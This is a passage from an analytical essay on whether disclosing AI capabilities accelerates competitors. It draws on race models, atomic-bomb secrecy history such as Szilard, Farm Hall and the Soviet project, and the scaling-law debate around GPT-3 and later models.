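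The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser tests its technology too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and the loser is usually weaker and less careful. This version probably describes AI better, since several companies already run powerful systems at the same time.

The paper illustrates its argument with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. American officials believed they were far behind and built rapidly, but by 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure of a large gap might have prevented the buildup. The Sputnik satellite was a genuine public demonstration by a close rival, and it led the American government to make its own satellite program a priority again.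 These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change spending, but they are weak evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without taking fewer precautions with each one.

### Do followers give up or gamble?

Disclosing a large lead can make a race safer if the team that is far behind stops competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that whether this happens depends on how hostile the states are. If they are only moderately adversarial, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work.

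*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in this position. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices. In the patent-race experiment described earlier, players who were behind made the least effort. One possible explanation for the difference is that catching up in a patent race takes a lot of work, whereas in this game a player could catch up by taking a risk. A company's board may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result is a reason to doubt that followers will give up when they learn how far behind they are.

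### When visibility makes restraint possible

The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume that competitors choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In this model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm can develop AI at full speed. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

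Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, self-interest can lead them to slow down to the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In this middle range, a tacit agreement to go slowly lasts only if firms can see each other's progress soon enough. If they see it only after a delay, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose the profit and discount rates are those in one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.40 to each firm, in units of its starting rate of profit. Breaking it is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, but 0.42 if the rival never notices.

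The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before they release a product, for example to an outside evaluator. The disclosures must be regular and believable to rivals, even when nothing major has happened. Announcing only occasional successes is a poor substitute, because rivals learn little about the firm's work in between.

### Disclosure that brings a benefit of its own

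Ding's model, in which a safety warning can prompt a competitor to speed up, also shows when such a warning reduces the overall risk of an accident. In the worked example, a warning lets defenders reduce that risk by 3 percentage points, while a competitor that speeds up increases it by 4. Warnings lower the risk on average if competitors speed up after fewer than 75 percent of them. At the rate of about 61 percent given earlier, each warning still reduces the risk by about 0.6 points. If competitors always sped up, each warning would increase it by 1 point.

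A laboratory would bear some of the harm from an accident, so if its only reason to publish is to make one less likely, it will publish only when it expects the risk to fall. This no longer holds if the laboratory has another reason to publish, and Ding counts publicity as one. A company that announces a dangerous capability partly to impress customers may find the announcement worthwhile even if it makes an accident more likely.

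Ding also adds a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer defenders. Some of the advanced laboratories use it instead of warning publicly, and competitors then speed up after only 8 percent of public warnings.

Another model suggests that requiring every firm to disclose more could be a mistake. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025), each firm has its own evidence about whether the same risky project is worthwhile, and the firms compete to invest first. If they are identical and the winner takes everything, competition eliminates all the gains, whatever they disclose. If some disclose more than others, policies that encourage all of them to disclose can backfire, especially when competition is severe. The paper recommends reducing winner-takes-all competition first and regulating transparency only once competition is mild enough. It measures economic welfare but does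 not model a catastrophe that harms everyone.

### Openness about capabilities and openness about methods

Bostrom separates these two kinds of openness, which matters for announcements that withhold the method. If developers share their algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then work near the frontier, and the leader finds it harder to pause or to accept safety measures that make its system less effective. Bostrom considers this closer competition more important than any general acceleration, because he expects a modest increase in openness to speed up development only slightly.

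Openness about capabilities does not equalize developers this directly, and Bostrom describes its effect as mixed. It helps outsiders forecast risks, prepare for them and invest in safety work where it is most needed. It also shows governments when and where to intervene, which might make them more likely to take over leading projects, whereas publishing the science and code might make a takeover harder by spreading the work more widely. But he also cites *Racing to the Precipice* as one simple model in which openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing about how to build AI.

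The benefits Bostrom has in mind come from knowing what AI can do and what developers plan, which does not require technical details. Announcing a capability without revealing the method can therefore provide most of these benefits while avoiding the direct harm of sharing code. But if the announcement leads followers to find the method themselves, the race may still become closer, though later than if the code had been shared.

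### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a fixed number of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix the competitors' budgets, although they suggest letting states choose how much to spend or whether to compete at all. This is a serious limitation here because good news about feasibility is most likely to change entry and spending. Disclosure might look safe in a model with a fixed set of competitors when in reality it would bring in several new ones.

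Both papers also treat information as something competitors either have or lack, whereas real companies choose what to reveal. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) finds that a leader sometimes discloses results that help its rival, because doing so signals commitment and may persuade the rival to quit. Competitors should therefore ask why a company announced something, as well as what the announcement shows.

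Another missing possibility is the bargain described in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Disclosure might help by showing which side is behind, but a follower that learns it is close behind may see less reason to accept.

A single winner is also a strong assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose two careful teams would share $300 million equally. If one skips precautions and doubles its speed, its share rises from $150 million to $200 million. A 25 percent chance of being found out brings its expected earnings back to $150 million, so its only gain is the money it saves on precautions.

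Inspection could therefore discourage recklessness even if competition stays just as strong. But inspectors need to know which precautions a company has taken, and they may learn nothing about those from an announcement of what its system can do.

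## What do the atomic bomb and other precedents show?

The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for the worry that announcing an AI capability could speed up rivals. Several countries were studying the same physics when the United States showed at Hiroshima that a bomb worked, and archives and secret recordings now reveal much of what its rivals believed before and after. Physicists had already argued over secrecy six years earlier, before any bomb existed.

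### Szilard's campaign for silence

In January 1939 physicists in several countries learned that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, it would start a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was then in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. His campaign later interested AI safety researchers. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a case study in which Katja Grace examines whether Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and reduced the danger.

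In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs these events from letters and interviews. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a research group in Paris, that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

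Szilard and his friends then sent a detailed proposal. Under this plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and American groups began to hold back papers.

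Joliot-Curie's group refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. If others published first, the group might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which it considered much closer than a bomb. Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An inaccurate American press release had also led the group to believe that the main result was already out.

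On April 7 the group sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. Fermi and Szilard's group had estimated two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to the German authorities. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

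Since these readers already knew that uranium could split, the case supports the feasibility mechanism more than the attention one. It is less clear how long silence would have delayed rivals. Only Fermi and Szilard's group was doing a similar experiment, so they and the French group could have kept the result quiet for a while, but others would surely have made the measurement eventually. The French group's concerns about credit, funding and untrustworthy competitors would be familiar to an AI company. However, the French group published a measurement that rivals could use in their own calculations, which is more than many capability announcements provide.

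### What self-censorship protected

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, Szilard first withheld his own February 1940 paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Columbia then agreed to keep secret Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a result without seeing its importance for bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that this voluntary scheme soon gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program.

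The carbon result may have been the most valuable of these secrets. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists already suspected that a reactor was possible, but they lacked this detail of the method. If AI is similar, a company that announces a capability but not the method may be withholding the more useful information.

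### Flerov and the missing papers

Soviet researchers learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far American and German nuclear research had advanced, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Two years later Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts.

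Flerov also had a personal reason to notice the silence, because American physicists had not responded when he helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, later said the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

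When a country's scientists stop publishing, their silence can be strong evidence of a secret program. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another country has a secret program, which would certainly stop its scientists from publishing. Without a program, there is a 5 percent chance that the papers would stop for some other reason. If the papers stop, the physicist should raise the chance of a secret program from 20 to 83 percent.

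But Flerov's letter may have had little effect. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was possible, and Moscow did nothing with it. Stalin ordered a small research project on September 28, 1942. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), links that order to separate intelligence about German work.

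The missing papers showed that Western scientists considered the subject important, but not that anyone had succeeded. They are therefore evidence for the attention mechanism, triggered here by concealment. AI companies could similarly reveal their interest in a promising subject if they suddenly stopped publishing on it, though a company that has never published much reveals little by staying silent.

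### Eight days at Farm Hall

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall in England and secretly recorded their conversations. Most had worked on the German uranium project, including Werner Heisenberg, its most influential scientist. They heard about Hiroshima shortly before dinner on August 6, 1945. Heisenberg did not believe the news, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945). Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker remarked that if the bomb was easy to make, the Allies must know that "we will soon find out how to do it". The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them, and they began to discuss how the Americans had done it.

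Later that evening Heisenberg estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He admitted he had never worked it out, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, point out that his own figures should have given 13 tons, and that his reasoning was wrong in any case. Heisenberg spent some of the following week on the problem and outlined a proper calculation to his colleagues on August 14. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had made such a calculation during the war.

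Heisenberg had known about fission for more than six years, but he seems to have lacked a reason to take the calculation seriously until the news gave him one. But the news also contained hints. That evening the scientists knew roughly how powerful the bomb was, how much the project had cost and how many people had worked on it, and they read the newspapers the next morning.

The transcripts leave room for dispute. As Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains, the recordings no longer exist, and the British transcribed only what they considered important. Most of the text survives only in English translation. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's means during the war. On this account, Hiroshima changed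 his view of how hard the task was. Heisenberg's recollections are contradictory. On August 6 he said he had told the Foreign Office about a year earlier that the Americans could not have a bomb. The next day he said he had told an SS official in July 1944 that they could certainly make one.

On either reading, Farm Hall supports the feasibility mechanism. It suggests that a capable AI team might correct a mistaken estimate within days of hearing that a competitor had succeeded. But Heisenberg produced only a calculation, which would have brought Germany little closer to a bomb. One of his colleagues remarked that Germany had put one man on separating uranium, while the Americans might have had ten thousand.

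### The Soviet Union after Hiroshima

Before Hiroshima, Soviet physicists had struggled to persuade their own government. In February 1941 Victor Maslov made a last attempt to win support for a military program, against strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Three years later Igor Kurchatov, the head of the small wartime project, was still asking for help. His letter to Lavrenti Beria, the chief of the secret police, described an enormous scientific effort abroad and called the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Beria already had detailed reports from his spies, but according to a Soviet intelligence officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly, he suspected they were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste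 money on a hopeless project.

That suspicion became untenable after Hiroshima. On August 20, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a special committee that had its own budget, controlled a new atomic industry and had power over the scientists and factories it needed. Holloway estimates that the project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May, the month Germany surrendered, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more for the main laboratory. By 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, many of them mining uranium.

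The timing suggests that Hiroshima mattered more than the end of the fighting in Europe. But besides proving that a bomb was feasible, the bombing was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and it showed that the United States was willing to use the weapon. Holloway thinks that Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the bomb itself, and that he would have wanted his own bomb even if President Truman had told him about the American one in advance. Soviet memoirs describe a conversation in July, after Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference, in which Stalin talked about speeding up the Soviet project.

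The Soviet case is strong evidence that proof of feasibility can redirect a rival's effort, though fear also contributed. It is poor evidence that drawing a rival's attention has this effect, since Stalin and Beria had known about the American project for years. A similar shock might lead a government to take over or finance an AI program. But a company that loses customers to a competitor faces a much smaller threat than Stalin did, and it cannot order hundreds of thousands of people to work on the problem.

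### Spies, uranium and the Smyth Report

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the decree. Much of that speed came from information about how to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the bomb used on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Carnegie Quarterly cites estimates that, without espionage, Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to finish a bomb, so spying saved them about two to three years. These estimates do not show how much time the news of Hiroshima saved, because they assume the Soviet Union would still have had that news.

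The supply of uranium also limited the pace of the Soviet project. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov reportedly thought saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which significantly held back the Soviet project. He also notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. Later programs knew from the start that a bomb was possible, so that knowledge alone did not make them faster than the Manhattan Project, though it may have persuaded them to begin.

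The Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, complicates the comparison. The US Army released it a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, before the Soviet decree. It explained which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, but left out many details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought rivals could easily learn the outline from newspapers, but critics replied that the outline might be the most useful part.

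The Soviets quickly translated the report, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Before the second edition, American officials deleted a sentence revealing that an unforeseen problem had almost stopped the reactors that made plutonium. The Russian translation was based mainly on the second edition but included the deleted sentence. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion may have drawn their attention to what the Americans wanted to hide.

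The leaders of the Soviet project probably learned little from the report, since Fuchs had already given them more. Their colleagues may have found it more useful. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists about the espionage, so he presented what he had learned from it as his own suggestions. With a published report, all of them could read which approaches had worked. The AI equivalent would be a company announcing a new capability and, a few days later, publishing a technical summary that named the successful approaches but omitted the details. Any later progress by rivals could come from either the announcement or the summary.

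The American forecasts of a Soviet bomb are a warning to any company that tries to estimate how long its lead will last. Gordin reports that Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone, estimated up to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, using less secret information, and came closer. Groves was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them.

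### The horsepox paper

In 2017 the public learned that a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. The team said its work could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared it would encourage someone to re-create smallpox, and thought the benefit was too small to justify the risk. Defenders replied that experts had considered such work feasible for years, and that governments needed to prepare for it.

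The journal *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its review committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The news had been out for months by then, so rejecting the paper could have protected only the method. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering such hazards before the research begins, when scientists and funders can still decide whether to do it. They also recommend weighing how much the information would help well-meaning people against how much it would help malicious ones.

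The news mainly drew the attention of specialists who already thought the synthesis possible, but it may have shown others that it was feasible. There is no public evidence that it prompted anyone to attempt the same with smallpox, so the case shows why people worry about such announcements but not that the worry is justified. It resembles commercial AI in that a company may also review a technical paper after its executives have announced the result. But virologists mainly worried about hostile outsiders, whereas AI companies also compete with skilled, well-funded rivals.

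### The four-minute mile

Only one other man ran a mile in under four minutes in the year after Roger Bannister first did it, in Oxford on May 6, 1954. Bannister ran 3:59.4, and John Landy of Australia ran 3:57.9 in Finland 46 days later, on June 21. The next three men to break four minutes, László Tábori, Chris Chataway and Brian Hewson, did so in the same London race on May 28, 1955. A popular story says that runners believed the feat was impossible until Bannister managed it, and that dozens then followed within a year, but this overstates the number who followed.

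Landy had been trying to break four minutes before Bannister succeeded, and had already run the mile in about 4:02 several times. Chataway, who had set the pace for part of Bannister's run, raced against Landy in Finland and pushed him to go faster. Bannister's example may have encouraged Landy, but having a strong opponent may have helped too.

The previous record of 4:01.4 had stood since 1945, but there is a more ordinary explanation for this than a mental barrier among runners. Gunder Hägg set that record in neutral Sweden, where he and Arne Andersson kept racing each other while the war disrupted athletics in much of Europe. Swedish officials then banned both men for accepting money.

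The dates give little support to either mechanism. The four-minute mile was already a famous goal, and a record less than two seconds slower had shown that it was probably within reach. The closest parallel in AI is a rival that has nearly achieved the same capability. An announcement might make that rival try harder, but the rival would learn little from it about whether the goal is possible.

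## Why did the scaling hypothesis sharpen the worry?

The German physicists at Farm Hall learned that a bomb was possible, but Germany lacked the industry to build one. A large AI company already has computers and staff, so if the scaling hypothesis is right, it may need only the confidence to spend more on them.

### When the result nearly gives away the recipe

If a company gets a new capability by taking a published design and training a version a hundred times larger, a rival that guesses this can start copying it immediately. The rival needs money and good engineers but no new idea, whereas if the capability came from an ingenious training algorithm, the rival would still have to find the algorithm after the announcement.

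OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen points out that GPT-3's design dated from early 2018 and that OpenAI trained it in about the simplest way possible, by having it predict the next piece of text from the internet. Yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do.

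GPT-3 is an imperfect example of an announcement that withholds the method, because OpenAI described the model in a paper. But competitors already knew most of the method, and the new information was that it kept working at this size.

Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. Wiener also thought the only secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. "Halfway" was a guess, but if a result depends mainly on scale, a competitor can buy much of what it still needs.

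Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought that belief had been missing. In remarks that Branwen quotes, he said that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed, and that researchers needed data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work. Conviction and money are still not enough, however, because reproducing a large model also takes small adjustments that Branwen warns against underestimating.

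### What the scaling laws predict

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The relationship is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026).

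OpenAI's GPT-3 paper extended these curves to larger models. Branwen uses its formula for the loss L after an amount of computation C:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

A petaflop/s-day is a unit of computation equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. At that loss, the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely options. The equivalent for GPT-2 on its own test text was about ten options.

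Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to compare a figure in base-2 logarithms with one in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73.

The exponent is small, so improvement takes a lot of computation. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 10 percent, and halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times as much. If the curve continued, a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would have a loss of 1.24, equivalent to choosing among 3.5 equally likely options. The gains appealed to investors because, though expensive, they seemed dependable.

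Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers put most of any increase in computation into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should instead grow about as fast as the model. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates at the 2025 frontier to this rebalancing and the earlier switch to the Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3.

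GPT-3's announcement correctly pointed rivals toward larger scale, but it was a poor guide to how they should balance parameters against training data. A rival that copied the model's most famous number, its 175 billion parameters, was copying an inefficient design.

### Branwen's account of OpenAI's bet

Branwen describes OpenAI as making a startup's bet that it knew "an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis was true. OpenAI and others had published the evidence, so the hypothesis was secret only in the sense that few people with large budgets believed it.

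Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis requires only one design that researchers can enlarge fairly uniformly. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers would have to invent the right algorithms, roughly one for each function of a mammal's brain, before they could enlarge them. He considered Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, too practical and too focused on the short term to make an expensive, speculative bet.

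Having less money also made it easier for OpenAI to bet on scaling. DeepMind had Google's backing and a large staff, so it could proceed slowly. OpenAI had neither, and Branwen thought it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose if scaling failed.

Branwen was an outsider who inferred what these laboratories believed from their publications and from researchers' public statements. A reader of a forum discussion that summer, *Are we in an AI overhang*, asked how anyone could know that Google had not already trained such a model and kept quiet. The public record is consistent with Branwen's explanation, but also with a company that believed in scaling and had other priorities.

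His forecast about imitators conflicts with the worry that announcements speed up rivals. He thought competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily, since the cost was trivial compared with other large scientific projects. But he thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, because they lacked "the courage of their convictions". On October 26, 2020, 152 days after the announcement, he noted that nobody had produced a comparable model. Nobody had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, except with designs that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

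He later changed his mind about the long run. In the essay, he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which much larger and more elaborate systems became ordinary, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes".

Five months of inaction show that a rival can see proof that something is feasible and still not act. A skeptic who expects gains to stop at some size can accept GPT-3's results and predict that gains will stop at the next size up. Attention may have mattered as much as proof. According to Branwen, the May paper attracted remarkably little interest, and the public noticed GPT-3 only after OpenAI let a limited number of people try it. More people were then looking at the model, though evidence of its abilities was already available.

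### Why reasonable people doubted it

Branwen is scathing about the skeptics, but he also sets out good reasons for doubt. Learning to reason by predicting text might require more text than exists, models too large for anyone to build, or a different design altogether. A model might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen himself had expected further scaling to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters, because several models released between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested that the curve was starting to flatten.

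Skeptics could also cite the formula. Branwen estimated that if GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, matching a human through scale alone would take 2.2 million times as much computation, at a cost of roughly $10 trillion in 2020. He expected this to fall to about $1 billion by 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it depends on a guess about human performance, but a company director could have read it as a reason to wait.

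The strongest objection may be that nobody knew what a lower loss would be worth. Branwen knew of no one who had quantitatively predicted GPT-3's abilities, or who could do so for the next model. Standard tests didn't show how flexible GPT-3 was either. A company's board could therefore accept the whole curve and still not know what the resulting model would allow the company to sell.

### Jones's forecast of an overhang

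In July 2020 the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones predicted a much faster response than Branwen did. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, he defined an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but don't yet realize it. Part of this is a compute overhang, when developers could buy far more computing power for training than anyone is using. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

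The large companies could afford to scale up GPT-3. Jones put the model's cost at $5 million for computation and perhaps $10 million for labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together had, very roughly, $100 billion a year for research and capital spending. A $1 billion project to scale GPT-3 up a hundredfold would have taken 1 percent of that.

Nine months later, Jones wrote in the comments that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He now took his phrase to cover at most 18 months, until January 2022. He still saw a substantial chance of a project ten times larger by then, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely.

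Even the smaller forecast was slightly too high. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion pieces of text, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or eight times as many. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations are roughly 65 times GPT-3's total. The project that came closest to Jones's hundredfold increase took two years and eight months to appear, and it came from OpenAI itself, not from a rival prompted by GPT-3.

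Jones gave two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly as he did, but he knew no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He had also underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the budgets. He still believed that companies could run AI projects on far larger budgets, so he thought the overhang was real but did not guarantee that anyone would use it.

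Another participant in the discussion compared the large technology companies to traditional carmakers, which could easily have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, but were slow to build them.

A hundredfold project might also have hit physical limits in 2020. One commenter argued that, according to Kaplan and colleagues' paper, the trend would run short of useful data at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Another pointed out that connecting 500,000 processors is a very different problem from connecting 500. Jones's explanation is about whether anyone wanted to try such a project, while these objections are about whether it would have worked.

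The response came slowly. A later comment reports that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously toward scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly. Falling costs and Google's own research might have led both laboratories the same way, which weakens the evidence that GPT-3 caused the shift.

Some readers feared that the discussion was hazardous. One asked whether a comment explaining why Google had not copied OpenAI should get much attention, since it amounted to an argument for competing with OpenAI. Another answered that technology executives could easily wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, especially now that OpenAI was offering GPT-3 to outside developers. The second view seems right, since a forum comment can hardly have added much to the attention a working product was already drawing.

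### Predictable gains and cautious investors

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) why scaling laws attract investment. A company can estimate a larger model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, before paying to train it, which lowers the risk of the project. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, so the company doesn't know everything that customers or criminals will be able to do with the model.

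A rival can also check the trend with small training runs. By the formula above, a run of one petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 2.57 and a run of 100 gives 2.06. Extending a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic graph gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's size, though the larger run needs less than 3 percent of GPT-3's computation. Real measurements are noisier, and a careful company would use many more than two runs. Still, a doubtful board can have the trend tested instead of trusting a competitor's claim, whereas Beria had to rely on his spies' reports about the American bomb.

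A rival could have checked the trend before GPT-3 existed, because Kaplan and colleagues had already published their curves. The GPT-3 announcement added only some evidence that the trend continued. It added much more information about what a lower loss would bring, since nobody could have inferred from the curves that the model would be able to learn from a few examples. An announcement is most informative when the loss falls as predicted but the model has an ability nobody expected.

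### Where the hypothesis stands in 2026

Scaling has worked far better than most of its critics expected, but the size of a training run now explains less of the progress. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run.

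That limit is still about 320 times what GPT-3 used. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good answers.

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between loss and ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so comparisons are meaningful mainly within one company, but both sets of figures show a developer can make a model much more capable without lowering its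 loss.

Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less computation to reach the same capability, but many innovations save much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small laboratory that tried such a design would see almost no benefit and might abandon it. If it then heard that a large company had used the design successfully, it would learn something it could not have discovered at its own scale.

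Followers may need far less computation than the leader did, so the leader's training cost is a poor guide to what a rival will spend. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall about sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objects that the estimate depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation. Matching a more efficient leader should be harder.

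### What rivals learn from an announcement now

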